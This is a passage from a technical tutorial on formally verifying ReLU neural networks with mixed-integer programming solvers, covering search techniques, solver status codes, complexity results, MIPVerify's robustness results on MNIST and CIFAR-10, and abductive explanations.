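Three linear programs prove the claim. The solver never has to fix a₂, so each infeasible branch rules out two of the four combinations.

Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* describes the same procedure for integer variables in general. If the relaxation gives a variable the value 5.7, one branch requires it to be at most 5 and the other at least 6. Each subproblem is a node of the search tree. A node needs no further branching if its relaxation is infeasible, or if the relaxation's solution gives a whole number to every variable that needs one, because that solution then solves the original problem. When there is an objective, the solver also drops any node whose relaxation has no better objective value than the best solution found so far,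 called the incumbent.

### Presolve and bound tightening

Real solvers add other methods to this core. Gurobi and IBM's CPLEX are commercial products, while SCIP and HiGHS are open source. Gurobi released version 14.0 in November 2026, and HiGHS (2026) released version 1.16.0 of its Python package the same month. SCIP is at version 10.1.0 or later, since the Linux distribution Debian (2026) packaged 10.1.0 in September. HiGHS is also the default MILP solver in MATLAB and SciPy.

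All four begin with presolve, which simplifies the problem before the search. In Gurobi's example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 15 and the variables are at most 7, 3 and 5. These limits add up to 15, so each variable must equal its limit, and the solver can delete all three variables and all four constraints. If the constraint required a sum of at least 16, presolve would prove the problem infeasible.

Bound tightening works in a similar way and can settle the one-input query without branching. The negated conclusion gives x ≤ h₁ − h₂ − 0.25. Since h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at least 0, x is at most 0.75. Then h₁ is at most 0.75 whichever value a₁ takes, so x is at most 0.5. Further rounds lower the limit on x to 0.25, then 0, then −0.25. From there h₁ is 0 and h₂ must be at least 0.25, so the limit keeps falling. In the ninth round it reaches −1.25, which contradicts x ≥ −1.

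The number of rounds this argument takes depends on the threshold. If the claim were o ≤ 0.001, each round would lower the limit by only 0.001, and reaching the contradiction would take 2,001 rounds. A solver would normally stop tightening long before that and start branching, which would still take three nodes.

Presolve matters a lot in practice. Gurobi (2022) reported a problem with 3,379,700 binary variables that presolve alone solved in under 70 seconds, and another with only 56 variables that the solver couldn't finish in 10,000 seconds. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how long a query will take. Gurobi (2023) also included a log in which the solver found a model with 548 integer variables infeasible after exploring 0 nodes.

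For verification, bound tightening mainly helps with proofs. It can rule out regions and stabilise neurons, but it doesn't produce an input on which the claim fails. By shrinking the problem, it also reduces the computation needed for every later step, including the search for counterexamples.

### The simplex method and warm starts

A search may solve thousands of linear programs, each only slightly different from its parent. The simplex method, which moves between corners of the region that the linear constraints allow, suits this well because after a branching step it can resume from the corner where the parent's calculation ended. This is called a warm start. Solvers usually use the dual simplex method for it, a variant that can start from a corner that violates the new bound and repair the violation in a few steps.

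The main alternative, the barrier method, moves through the interior of the region and is often faster on a single large linear program. But according to Gurobi's *Die Algorithmen* (2016), it needs dozens of computationally intensive iterations per solve, and warm-starting it was still an unsolved research problem.

The simplex method also has a simple test for infeasibility, which *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states as a formal rule. If a variable lies outside its bounds, and no variable it depends on can move in a direction that would bring it closer to them, the linear program has no solution. In the branch a₁ = 1, for example, o equals −h₂ and must rise to 0.25. Only a lower h₂ would raise o, and h₂ is already at its minimum of 0.

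Infeasible queries tend to require the largest searches, so solving linear programs faster is especially useful for proofs. Gurobi 14.0 added a parallel version of the dual simplex method. Gurobi's *What's New* reports average speedups over 13.0 of 24% for dual simplex and 26% for mixed-integer problems, measured on the company's own library of models, so the gain on neural network queries may be larger or smaller.

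### Cutting planes

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that excludes fractional solutions of the relaxation but keeps every solution of the original problem. In the example, h₁ − h₂ − x ≤ 0 holds in both branches. Since a₁ must be 0 or 1, the inequality holds for the whole query, and the solver may add it at the root. The cut contradicts o ≥ 0.25, so the solver doesn't need to branch.

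"Lift-and-project" cuts come from this kind of argument about the two values of a binary variable, and Gurobi lists them among the additions to version 9.5. A solver doesn't add every possible cut because, according to Gurobi, there are usually far too many and each one makes the relaxations slower to solve. Solvers therefore look for cuts that the current fractional solution violates.

Cuts usually help with proofs, by making branches infeasible sooner. They can also help find a counterexample indirectly, by pushing a relaxation closer to a real solution. Anderson and colleagues show that the big-M relaxation of even a single neuron with several inputs is looser than it has to be, so these neurons offer more opportunities for cuts.

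### Choosing the branching variable

In the example, the tree has three nodes if the solver branches on a₁ first, but seven if it starts with a₂. Setting a₂ = 1 gives h₂ = −x and x ≤ 0, while setting a₂ = 0 gives h₂ = 0 and x ≥ 0. In both cases the relaxation still reaches o = 0.5 at x = 0, so the solver has to branch on a₁ in each half.

This could happen in practice because a feasibility query has no objective to draw the relaxation towards o = 0.5. The simplex method may therefore stop at another corner, such as x = −0.5, h₁ = 0.25, h₂ = 0.5, a₁ = 0.25 and a₂ = 0.5. A simple rule is to branch on the variable whose value is closest to one half. Here that rule selects a₂, which is the wrong choice.

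Gurobi (2017) calls the choice of branching variable "crucial for limiting search tree size". Modern solvers estimate how much branching on each candidate would change the relaxation, either by trying it briefly or by using the results of earlier branches. Trying a₁ would show at once that both of its branches are infeasible. Good choices help mostly with proofs, because a proof has to close every branch. A search for a counterexample can succeed despite many bad choices if it happens to enter the right branch early.

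Solvers can also recover from a bad choice by analysing why a branch failed. Suppose the solver has fixed a₂ = 1 and then finds that both values of a₁ are infeasible. Neither contradiction used a₂ = 1, so the same argument rules out a₂ = 0, and the solver can skip that half of the tree. Katz and colleagues describe a larger case in which the solver makes eight nested splits and then finds a contradiction caused by split 5. It can then undo splits 8, 7 and 6 together without trying their alternatives.

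*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) introduces a new form of this technique, called conflict analysis, which uses cuts to derive the reason for a failure. It also reports improved branching rules. On the paper's mixed-integer linear test set, SCIP 10.0 was about 2% faster on average than 9.0, and 8% faster on problems that took at least one version 100 seconds or more. Its average search tree on the full set was slightly larger, at 2,659 nodes against 2,614, so node counts alone don't measure speed.

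### Heuristics that look for a solution early

A heuristic searches quickly for a solution, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. In a verification query, a solution is a counterexample, so heuristics are the part of the solver that helps most when the claim is false.

For the same two neurons, the claim h₁ + h₂ < 0.9 is false. h₁ + h₂ is the distance of x from 0, so the claim fails whenever x is at least 0.9 or at most −0.9. The query adds the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.9, and one corner of its relaxation is x = 0.8, h₁ = 0.9, h₂ = 0, a₁ = 0.9 and a₂ = 0. The real network gives a sum of 0.8 at that input, so this point isn't a counterexample.

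But a₁ is close to 1, so a rounding heuristic of the kind Gurobi describes would fix a₁ = 1, keep a₂ = 0 and solve the linear program again. That gives h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so the solver would return some x between 0.9 and 1 without branching, and every such x is a real counterexample.

An even simpler heuristic for neural networks is to run the network on the input from any relaxation solution. If the output violates the claim, the input is a counterexample. A general-purpose solver receives only the constraints, not the network they describe, so the user or the verifier has to supply this step.

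Heuristics are still being actively developed. Gurobi 14.0 adds one for problems whose relaxations are hard to solve, and an option to run an existing heuristic inside the search tree. If the claim is true, the effort spent on heuristics is wasted. Users who expect one answer or the other can change what the solver prioritises. The *Gurobi Implementation Roadmap* for users of the AMPL modelling language lists a setting called mipfocus, where 1 favours finding solutions, 2 favours proving optimality and 3 favours improving the bound.

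The two tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. One example is bppc6-06, a packing problem in MIPLIB, a public library of test problems. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026), Gurobi 9.0 found the best known solution in December 2019 after about 11 hours on 48 threads. Almost seven years later, in November 2026, the researcher Dmitry Rybin reported that an AI agent running GPT-6.2 Astra had proved this solution optimal in 20 minutes, though MIPLIB still listed the problem as open.

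### Feasibility or the smallest margin

The query so far has no objective. We can instead leave out the negated conclusion and minimise the margin by which the claim holds, as with o₁ − o₂ in the two-input network. In the one-input example the margin is 0.25 − o, and the claim holds if this is never negative.

During a minimisation, the solver keeps an upper and a lower bound on the true minimum. The upper bound is the incumbent's margin, since some input achieves it. The lower bound is the smallest relaxation value among the nodes that are still open or have reached a final value, and no input can have a margin below it. Gurobi calls the difference between the two bounds the gap.

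At the root of the example, the relaxation allows o = 0.5, so the lower bound is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Solving the branch a₁ = 1 gives a margin of 0.25, but the overall bound stays at −0.25 because the other branch is still open. Once the solver closes that branch too, the bound rises to 0.25, which proves the claim because it is above zero.

In this example 0.25 is also the exact minimum, but a proof only needs a positive lower bound. Suppose that in a larger network the best input found so far has a margin of 0.9 and the lower bound has reached 0.1. Every possible margin is then at least 0.1, so the solver can stop, even though it may be far from finding the true minimum. It can also stop as soon as it finds an input with a margin of 0 or less, which is a tie or a violation. Without this second rule, it would keep searching for the input that violates the claim most.

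Gurobi has a stopping limit for each purpose, listed as "bestbndstop" and "bestobjstop" in its result codes for AMPL. When ties count as failures, the limit on the lower bound should be slightly above 0, because a bound of exactly 0 still allows a tie.

In a feasibility query, presolve can use the negated conclusion straight away, as it did in the nine rounds of bound tightening. A plain minimisation has no such constraint, but a user can recover much of the effect by setting a cutoff of 0, which makes the solver ignore any solution with a margin above 0.

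Minimisation gives more information than a feasibility query when time runs out. A feasibility query that stops early without a solution leaves the claim undecided, while a minimisation still gives a lower bound. If that bound is above zero, the claim is proved despite the time limit. A bound of −0.02 suggests that a little more time might be enough, although closing the remaining gap can be the slowest part. Minimisation also measures how robust a correct prediction is, which helps when comparing networks.

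### What each status means for the claim

When a solver stops, it returns a status code. The names below follow Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes*, and IBM's *Solution Status Codes by Number in the CPLEX Callable Library (C API)* has separate codes for most of the same outcomes. The table ignores rounding errors and, unless otherwise noted, assumes a correct encoding.

| Status | Feasibility query with the negated conclusion | Minimising the margin |
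|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | The premises entail the claim | The premises contradict each other |
| Optimal | The solution is a counterexample | Entailed if the minimum is above 0; otherwise a tie or a violation |
| Time, node or memory limit | Open, unless the solver has already found a solution | Entailed if the lower bound is above 0; refuted if the incumbent is below 0; otherwise usually open |
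| Infeasible or unbounded | Solve again for a definite status | Solve again; either result points to a mistake in the encoding |
| Unbounded | Impossible without an objective | Some variable lacks a necessary bound |
| Cutoff | Does not arise | Entailed, if the cutoff was 0 |
| Numerical difficulties | Open | Open |

The status "optimal" can mislead people who are new to feasibility queries. With no objective, every solution is equally good, so the solver reports the first one it finds as optimal. That solution is a counterexample to the entailment the user wanted to prove.

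"Infeasible" means different things in the two columns. In a feasibility query, it proves the entailment. In a margin minimisation, it means there is a mistake, because the only constraints are the premises and any real input satisfies them. Minimisation therefore includes a basic check against vacuous entailment without extra computation.

For feasibility queries, an irreducible infeasible subsystem can provide some of the same protection. This is a set of constraints that has no solution but gains one if any single constraint is removed. Hojny and colleagues have added a tool to SCIP 10.0 that looks for such sets. If the set it finds doesn't include the negated conclusion, the premises must contradict each other. A set that does include it is reassuring but not conclusive, since the premises might still contain a separate contradiction.

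The combined status "infeasible or unbounded" comes from presolve. According to Gurobi, some of its presolve simplifications make it impossible to distinguish the two cases. To find out which one applies, the user can set the parameter DualReductions to 0, reset the model and solve it again. In a robustness query the inputs have finite ranges, so every neuron and margin is also finite, and a correctly written query can't be unbounded. Solving again is still safer than counting the status as a proof, because a forgotten input range can make the problem unbounded.

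"Unbounded" on its own is easy to misread too. According to Gurobi's documentation, it means only that the solver has found a direction in which the objective could improve forever if the model had a feasible solution, which it may not.

Gurobi returns another status when it stops at a limit on the objective or the bound. Because this status is the same for both limits, a script must also check the lower bound and the incumbent to distinguish a proof from a counterexample.

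Some users want evidence for "infeasible" beyond the status code. For a linear program, a combination of the constraints can certify infeasibility. But the root relaxation in the one-input example is feasible, so no single combination of its constraints can certify the result, and a proof needs one for each of the two branches. HiGHS 1.12.0 fixed a bug that affected infeasible MILPs like this one, whose relaxations are feasible.

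### How large the search can become

With n unstable neurons, a search tree that separates every on/off combination has 2ⁿ leaves and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes. Branching on a₂ first produced such a tree, with n = 2 and seven nodes. Binary variables for the negated conclusion can multiply the number of nodes further, but running one query per rival class avoids these variables.

Combining 20 copies of the one-input network shows how this growth happens. Each copy has its own input, their outputs are added, and the claim to check is that the total is at most 0.25. The true total is always 0, but in the relaxation each copy can contribute up to 0.5 until the solver has fixed its a₁, so a single unfixed copy keeps a branch feasible. Plain branch and bound therefore needs at least 2²⁰ leaves (just over a million) and about two million nodes in total, compared with three nodes for one copy.

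Interval-based bound tightening doesn't help at the root, because the other 19 copies leave so much room in the total. Adding 20 cuts, one per copy, that each limit a copy's output to at most 0 proves the claim at the root without branching. The 2ⁿ figure is thus an upper limit on what an exhaustive search needs, and the methods added to the core search can eliminate branching that would otherwise produce a million leaves.

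In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested networks for a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations. Their solver, Reluplex, extends the simplex method with rules for ReLUs and splits on a neuron only when simpler repairs keep failing. It proved one property for 41 of the networks with 1,522,384 splits in total, or about 37,000 per network, and ran out of time on four others. They found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the rest.

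They also gave Gurobi eight simpler queries, all with solutions, on two of these networks. It solved three in about a second each and hit the four-hour limit on the other five. Judging by its logs, it finished quickly whenever it didn't need to branch and timed out whenever it did. The encoding probably made this worse by using a single very large M for every neuron, which left the triangles very loose. The result is therefore poor evidence of what Gurobi can do with good bounds, and even poorer evidence of what current versions can do.

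### Why no method avoids the worst case

Katz and colleagues also prove that deciding whether such a query has a solution is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time.

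Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. Writing down the input might take very many digits, but a list of which neurons are on can serve as the certificate instead. The remaining problem is then a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

To prove that the problem is as hard as any in NP, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or negated variables with "or". An example of a clause is "p or q or not r". Represent true as 1 and false as 0, so that "not r" becomes 1 − r. One ReLU can then evaluate the clause:

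y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

If p = 0, q = 0 and r = 1, the inner sum is 0 and y = 1 − 1 = 0, so the clause is false. If p = 1, q = 1 and r = 0, the sum is 3, the ReLU receives −2 and returns 0, and y = 1. Because of the ReLU, a clause with three true parts gives the same y as a clause with one.

The network's output is the sum of the y values for all the clauses. With m clauses, the query is whether that output can equal m, which happens only if every clause is true. A solver that answered all such queries quickly would therefore solve all 3-SAT problems quickly.

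The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, so the proof has to exclude values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues do this with a small ε and two more ReLUs per input, requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. This step fails as printed, because at x = 0.5 both terms are 0, which is within the permitted range. The theorem still holds, because a different constraint excludes these values. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) is the distance of x from 0.5, so requiring it to equal 0.5 leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

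If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no complete method can settle every query in polynomial time, whether it is a MILP solver, an SMT solver or a specialised verifier. This limit does not determine how hard a particular network is to verify. The 20 copies show that a query can be impractical for plain branch and bound and still have a very short proof.

Every false claim can be refuted with a short counterexample, but proving an entailment means showing that the query has no solution. If NP differs from coNP, as most researchers also expect, some true claims about ReLU networks have no polynomial-length proof in any proof system that a computer can check efficiently.

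## Proving robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 2017–2019

Researchers could predict little from worst-case results about how a solver would perform on a particular trained network, so they had to test it. Four groups did so with MILP solvers between May and December 2017.

Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, computed how much total change to its input a classifier can tolerate. They used interval arithmetic to choose a separate M for each neuron and to remove the stable neurons. Some of their queries on networks with 100 or 200 hidden neurons still exceeded a one-hour limit. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used a single "sufficiently large" M. They took under a second to find a situation in which a controller for balancing a pole on a cart pushes the cart the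 wrong way. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, alternated between a fast local search for the highest output and a MILP query that checks whether any input gives a higher one. Fischetti and Jo solved small MILPs once per network to tighten the bounds. The solver then finished 67% of problems within five minutes on their largest network, which had 70 hidden neurons, up from 7%.

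The largest network in these four papers had 1,500 neurons. Tjeng and colleagues tested their verifier, MIPVerify, on networks with up to 107,496 neurons and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2019. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, treats MIPVerify as a direct extension of Lomuscio and Maganti's approach that computes bounds in advance, and most of the progress came from those bounds.

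### The robustness query

The experiments use two standard image datasets. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

The robustness query is the strict form of the one introduced earlier. The solver searches for a changed image in which every pixel stays within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1, and some wrong label scores strictly higher than the true one.

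With ε = 0.1, a mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can take any value from 0.4 to 0.6, and a pixel at 1 can take any value from 0.9 to 1. All 784 pixels of an MNIST image can change at once and independently.

Repeating the query for each of the 10,000 test images gives the adversarial error, the share of images that have a counterexample. This includes images the network gets wrong without any change. An attack gives only a lower bound on the adversarial error, and an incomplete verifier gives only an upper bound. A complete verifier gives the exact value if it settles every query.

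### Progressive bound tightening

Interval arithmetic, the method used for the two-input network, is fast, but its bounds get looser from layer to layer. Linear programming gives tighter bounds by maximising and then minimising a neuron's input sum over the LP relaxation of all the earlier layers. This keeps track of how the earlier neurons depend on each other, but it can require solving two linear programs per neuron.

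Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, give an example in which interval arithmetic produces loose bounds. An input x lies between 0 and 1, and two neurons receive x + 2 and 2 − x. Both neurons are always on, so their outputs always add up to 4. Interval arithmetic bounds the outputs separately, at 2 to 3 and 1 to 2, and therefore bounds the total only between 3 and 5.

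A neuron in the next layer receives this total minus 3.5. Interval arithmetic bounds this input between −0.5 and 1.5, so the neuron appears to be unstable and to need a binary variable. Linear programming shows that the input is exactly 0.5, which proves that the neuron is always on.

If the neuron subtracts 2 instead of 3.5, interval arithmetic gives a range of 1 to 3. Linear programming would narrow this to exactly 2, but that would be wasted effort because the neuron is stable and its encoding is y = x either way.

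Tjeng and colleagues build their procedure on this observation. For each neuron, the verifier does the following:

1. Compute an upper bound by interval arithmetic. If it is 0 or less, stop, because the neuron is always off.
2. Compute a lower bound by interval arithmetic. If it is 0 or more, stop, because the neuron is always on.
3. If neither holds, repeat both steps with linear programming, again stopping as soon as one bound settles the matter.
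4. If the neuron is still unstable, give it a binary variable and use the best bounds found as the constants in its big-M constraints.

The verifier therefore solves linear programs only where the result could change the MILP. Similarly, once the bounds on the output scores show that a label can't have the highest score, the verifier drops that label and stops refining its bounds.

An even tighter method keeps the binary variables and solves a MILP for each bound. Cheng and colleagues used this method for some neurons and warned that the bounds are correct only if the solver finishes. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that this is too pessimistic, because a solver that stops early can still return a proven bound. Their own experiments nevertheless used no bounding method tighter than linear programming.

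Researchers still study how to divide time between computing bounds and searching. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) reports that methods that compute loose bounds quickly verify more instances when the time limit is short.

### Bounds for one image at a time

The bounds also depend on which inputs they cover. Fischetti and Jo computed theirs for all possible images and saved them to a file for reuse. MIPVerify computes new bounds for each test image, covering only the small region within ε of it. A neuron that switches on for some digits and off for others may well be stable for all the slightly altered versions of one image of a 7.

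Reusable bounds made more sense for Fischetti and Jo's problem than for a robustness query with a fixed ε, which limits the inputs to a small region. Fischetti and Jo were looking for the smallest total change that produces a chosen wrong label, and most of their experiments set no limit on the change to any single pixel, so they had no such region.

### How much each measure helps

Tjeng and colleagues tested their verifier with one measure removed at a time, using a small convolutional MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and ε = 0.1. Build time is the time spent computing bounds, and solve time is how long the solver then takes to answer the query. The solver was limited to 1,200 seconds per image, and all times are averages in seconds.

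| Version | Build | Solve | Total | Nodes (mean) | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0 |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0 |
| Bounds over all valid images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Same constant in both big-M constraints | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 1,279.06 | 3.00% |

The full verifier spends about 98% of its time computing bounds. For more than 95% of the images, the solver then finishes without branching.

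Progressive tightening halves the total time, while the search averages 1.91 nodes with or without it. This is consistent with the argument that the skipped linear programs would not have improved the MILP.

Using bounds over all valid images cuts the build time but makes the solve time about 700 times longer. The build time in the table excludes the 3,593 seconds spent computing the reusable bounds, which adds only 0.36 seconds per image over 10,000 images.

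The version in the last row replaces both constants with the larger of −l and u, as three of the earlier verifiers do. The solve time rises from 0.08 to 133 seconds, as expected, but most of the extra time goes into building. The number of linear programs can't explain that, because the version without progressive tightening skips interval arithmetic after the first layer and still needs only 7.66 seconds. One possible cause is that bounds of −M and M make every neuron look unstable, so each linear program must include the full set of inequalities for thousands of neurons. If so, the test exaggerates the slowdown for a verifier such as Cheng and colleagues', which removes stable neurons first.

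Tjeng and colleagues used the ablation to estimate how their verifier's speed compared with that of the four earlier MILP verifiers, none of which had public code. They expected theirs to be several orders of magnitude faster than three of them and at least one order faster than Fischetti and Jo's. Their verifier was almost certainly faster, but the size of the speedup is uncertain because the estimates extrapolate from one network.

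### Exact error rates

For the small convolutional network, the verifier settled all 10,000 queries and found an adversarial error of 4.38%. According to Tjeng and colleagues, this was the first exact figure for an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. Previously, the best attack had given a lower bound of 4.11% for this network, and the best incomplete method an upper bound of 5.82%. The network misclassifies 189 test images even when they are unaltered, so the other 249 of the 438 failures occur only when the images are altered.

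The table shows this result with four others. A range in the fifth column means that some queries timed out.

| Network | ε | Error without changes | Found by PGD attack | MIPVerify | Best earlier upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Same design, trained for ε = 0.4 | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
| Large convolutional, MNIST | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 4.45% |
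| One hidden layer of 500, MNIST | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 34.77% |
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 78.52% |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard attack that starts from a random point in the allowed region and repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the network's error. If a step takes the image outside the region, PGD moves it back in. The attack succeeds only if its starting point leads to a counterexample.

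At ε = 0.1, PGD missed 27 of the small network's 438 failures. For the version with ε = 0.4, it missed 976 of 4,898, or about one in five. The misses were most common for images whose nearest counterexample lies almost ε away, probably because PGD then reaches one from only a small part of the region. Tjeng and colleagues observe that someone could exploit this by training a network so that most of its counterexamples lie close to that limit, which would make it look robust when tested with PGD even though it isn't. However, their analysis of the misses used a single random start per image, and repeated starts would probably find more failures.

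The CIFAR-10 result drew attention because the network had 107,496 ReLUs, far more than any network that a complete verifier had handled before, and only 31 images (0.31%) timed out. But the network misclassifies 72.93% of the unperturbed images, so robustness is in question only for the other 2,707. The timeouts are still only about 1.1% of those.

Tjeng and colleagues also report that MIPVerify was roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest ε at which a network gives a chosen wrong label. The networks had only two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons. The Reluplex times came from another group's paper, so the hardware may have differed, but that would not normally account for a factor of 100.

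On the same small networks, the best incomplete methods could certify less than half of the true distance to the nearest counterexample. If a network was robust to changes of up to 0.1, these methods could certify it only for changes of less than 0.05.

Verification time also depended on the solver. On the small convolutional network, Gurobi averaged 3.52 seconds per image, compared with 18.92 for Cbc and 35.78 for GLPK, both open-source solvers. GLPK timed out so often that its results only narrowed the error to between 3.50% and 7.30%. MIPVerify's documentation now recommends Gurobi or HiGHS.

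### Unstable neurons and solving time

Tjeng and colleagues' results confirm that the number of neurons is a poor guide to solving time:

| Network | Neurons | Unstable (mean) | Labels ruled out (mean) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.52 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.74 |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.33 |
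| Two hidden layers of 200 | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.69 |
| One hidden layer of 500 | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 |
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15.23 |

The first two networks differ only in their weights. Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the worst error within ε, while adversarial training trains the network on examples produced by an attack. The second network has 4.5 times as many unstable neurons and takes 39 times as long to verify.

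Only unstable neurons need binary variables, and *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states that removing k unstable ReLUs divides the worst-case search size by 2ᵏ. For these two networks that factor would be about 2⁴²⁵, so the worst case predicts which network takes longer but not by how much.

The solver's work also varied widely around these averages. Even for the adversarially trained network, it needed no branching on at least half of the images, but it needed more than 20,000 nodes on 1% of them and timed out on 3%.

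Solve time depends on more than the number of unstable neurons. The residual network has by far the most unstable neurons but is one of the faster networks to verify, because an unstable neuron adds little time if the solver never has to branch on it. The solver needed three nodes or fewer for 95% of this network's images. The network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons has slightly fewer unstable neurons than the large convolutional network but takes nearly seven times as long. Its bounds never ruled out any wrong label, so the solver had to consider all of them.

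A comparison of existing networks can't separate the effect of stability from other effects of training. Xiao and colleagues tested it more directly by adding a term to the training objective that penalises unstable neurons:

−tanh(1 + u·l)

The product u·l is negative exactly when the bounds have opposite signs. The term is close to −1 when u·l is well above 0 and rises towards 1 as u·l becomes more negative. Training therefore pushes each neuron towards being always on or always off near each training image.

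They then trained MNIST networks that differed only in the weight on this term. A network trained with a high weight had 16% as many unstable neurons as one trained without the term, and MIPVerify solved its queries 65 times faster. The network's test accuracy was one percentage point lower. With weights that lowered accuracy by less than half a point, MIPVerify was 4 to 13 times faster. This is good evidence that unstable neurons themselves slow the solver down.

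The trade-off was worse on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, the term raised the share of images that the verifier could prove robust within 120 seconds from 7.09% to 20.27%. But ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, and accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%, so the new network was quite possibly less robust even though it was easier to verify.

Small weights also slow queries. Tjeng and colleagues took the network with one hidden layer of 500 units, set the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and 25% of its second-layer weights to zero, and rescaled the rest. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the average query time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and timeouts fell from 16.5% to 3.2%. The proofs apply only to the pruned network.

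### Networks that remained out of reach

All the networks in the two tables above had some form of robust training, which tends to stabilise neurons. The effect can be specific to the ε used in training. In the small convolutional network with certified training for ε = 0.1, the number of unstable neurons rises sharply once ε exceeds 0.102. The good results at 0.1 therefore don't show that the verifier could handle the same network at 0.15.

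Robust training alone is not always enough either. Xiao and colleagues trained another network of the same small convolutional design on adversarial examples, without trying to keep its weights sparse. With an hour per image, MIPVerify could prove robustness for only 19 of the first 100 test images. After they penalized large weights during training and removed the very small ones, MIPVerify proved robustness for 89% of the full test set with two minutes per image. The adversarially trained network in the table above was also trained with such a penalty.

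For the network with one hidden layer of 500 units, an incomplete method by Raghunathan and colleagues certified 372 images on which MIPVerify timed out. Their method uses a different relaxation, and they had trained the network specifically to do well under it. Combining the two sets of proofs would lower the upper bound on the network's adversarial error from 30.81% to 27.09%.

Other users had less success. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) reports using MIPVerify on two shallow MNIST networks but abandoning it for larger ones, because deeper networks and convolutional layers made it much slower. It also reports that robust networks were harder to verify than ordinary ones when the task was to find, within 240 seconds, the smallest total change that causes an error. A robust network needs a larger change, so the solver has to rule out a larger region before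 it can prove that no smaller change works. This finding does not necessarily contradict the results on stability, which came from a different task.

MILP remained competitive on small networks for some years. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that a MILP-based tool completely or almost completely verified the usual MNIST benchmarks and the smallest CIFAR-10 one in under 50 seconds per image, outperforming three specialised branch-and-bound verifiers. On the larger benchmark networks, encoding the whole network as a MILP was impractical, and the specialised verifiers did better.

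## Explaining a prediction by repeated entailment checks, 2018–2019

A robustness proof shows that small changes to the input don't change a prediction, but it doesn't identify which parts of the input the prediction depends on. Similar queries can identify them. In 2018, Ignatiev and colleagues published a method that repeatedly queries a solver about a single prediction, fixing different input values each time. It ends with a set of values that is enough to guarantee the prediction.

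LIME, one of the best-known earlier explanation methods, perturbs an input and uses the resulting changes in the prediction to estimate which features matter most. It does not guarantee that another input sharing all the features it highlights will get the same prediction.

### Abductive explanations and prime implicants

An abductive explanation is a minimal subset of an input's feature values that, together with the network's constraints and the features' ranges, entails the prediction. Minimal means that if any one value is dropped, the rest no longer entail the prediction. For the two-input network and the input (0.7, 0.2), x₁ = 0.7 is an abductive explanation of class 1. The full pair also entails class 1, but it isn't an abductive explanation because x₂ = 0.2 is redundant.

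Abduction is reasoning backwards from an observation to hypotheses that would entail it. Here the prediction is the observation, the feature values are the hypotheses, and the network's constraints are the background knowledge.

Logicians have long studied the same idea under the name "prime implicant". An implicant of a formula is a list of true-or-false facts that entails it, and it is prime if removing any fact breaks the entailment. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a classifier with three yes-or-no features, p, q and r, that returns 1 exactly when "(p and q) or r" is true. The prime implicants of this formula are "p and q" and "r". The longer list "p, q and r" is an implicant but not prime.

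For a network, C stands for the fixed feature values, F for the network's constraints and E for the prediction. C and F together entail E exactly when C entails "if F then E". An abductive explanation is therefore a prime implicant of "if F then E" whose facts, such as x₁ = 0.7, all come from the given input.

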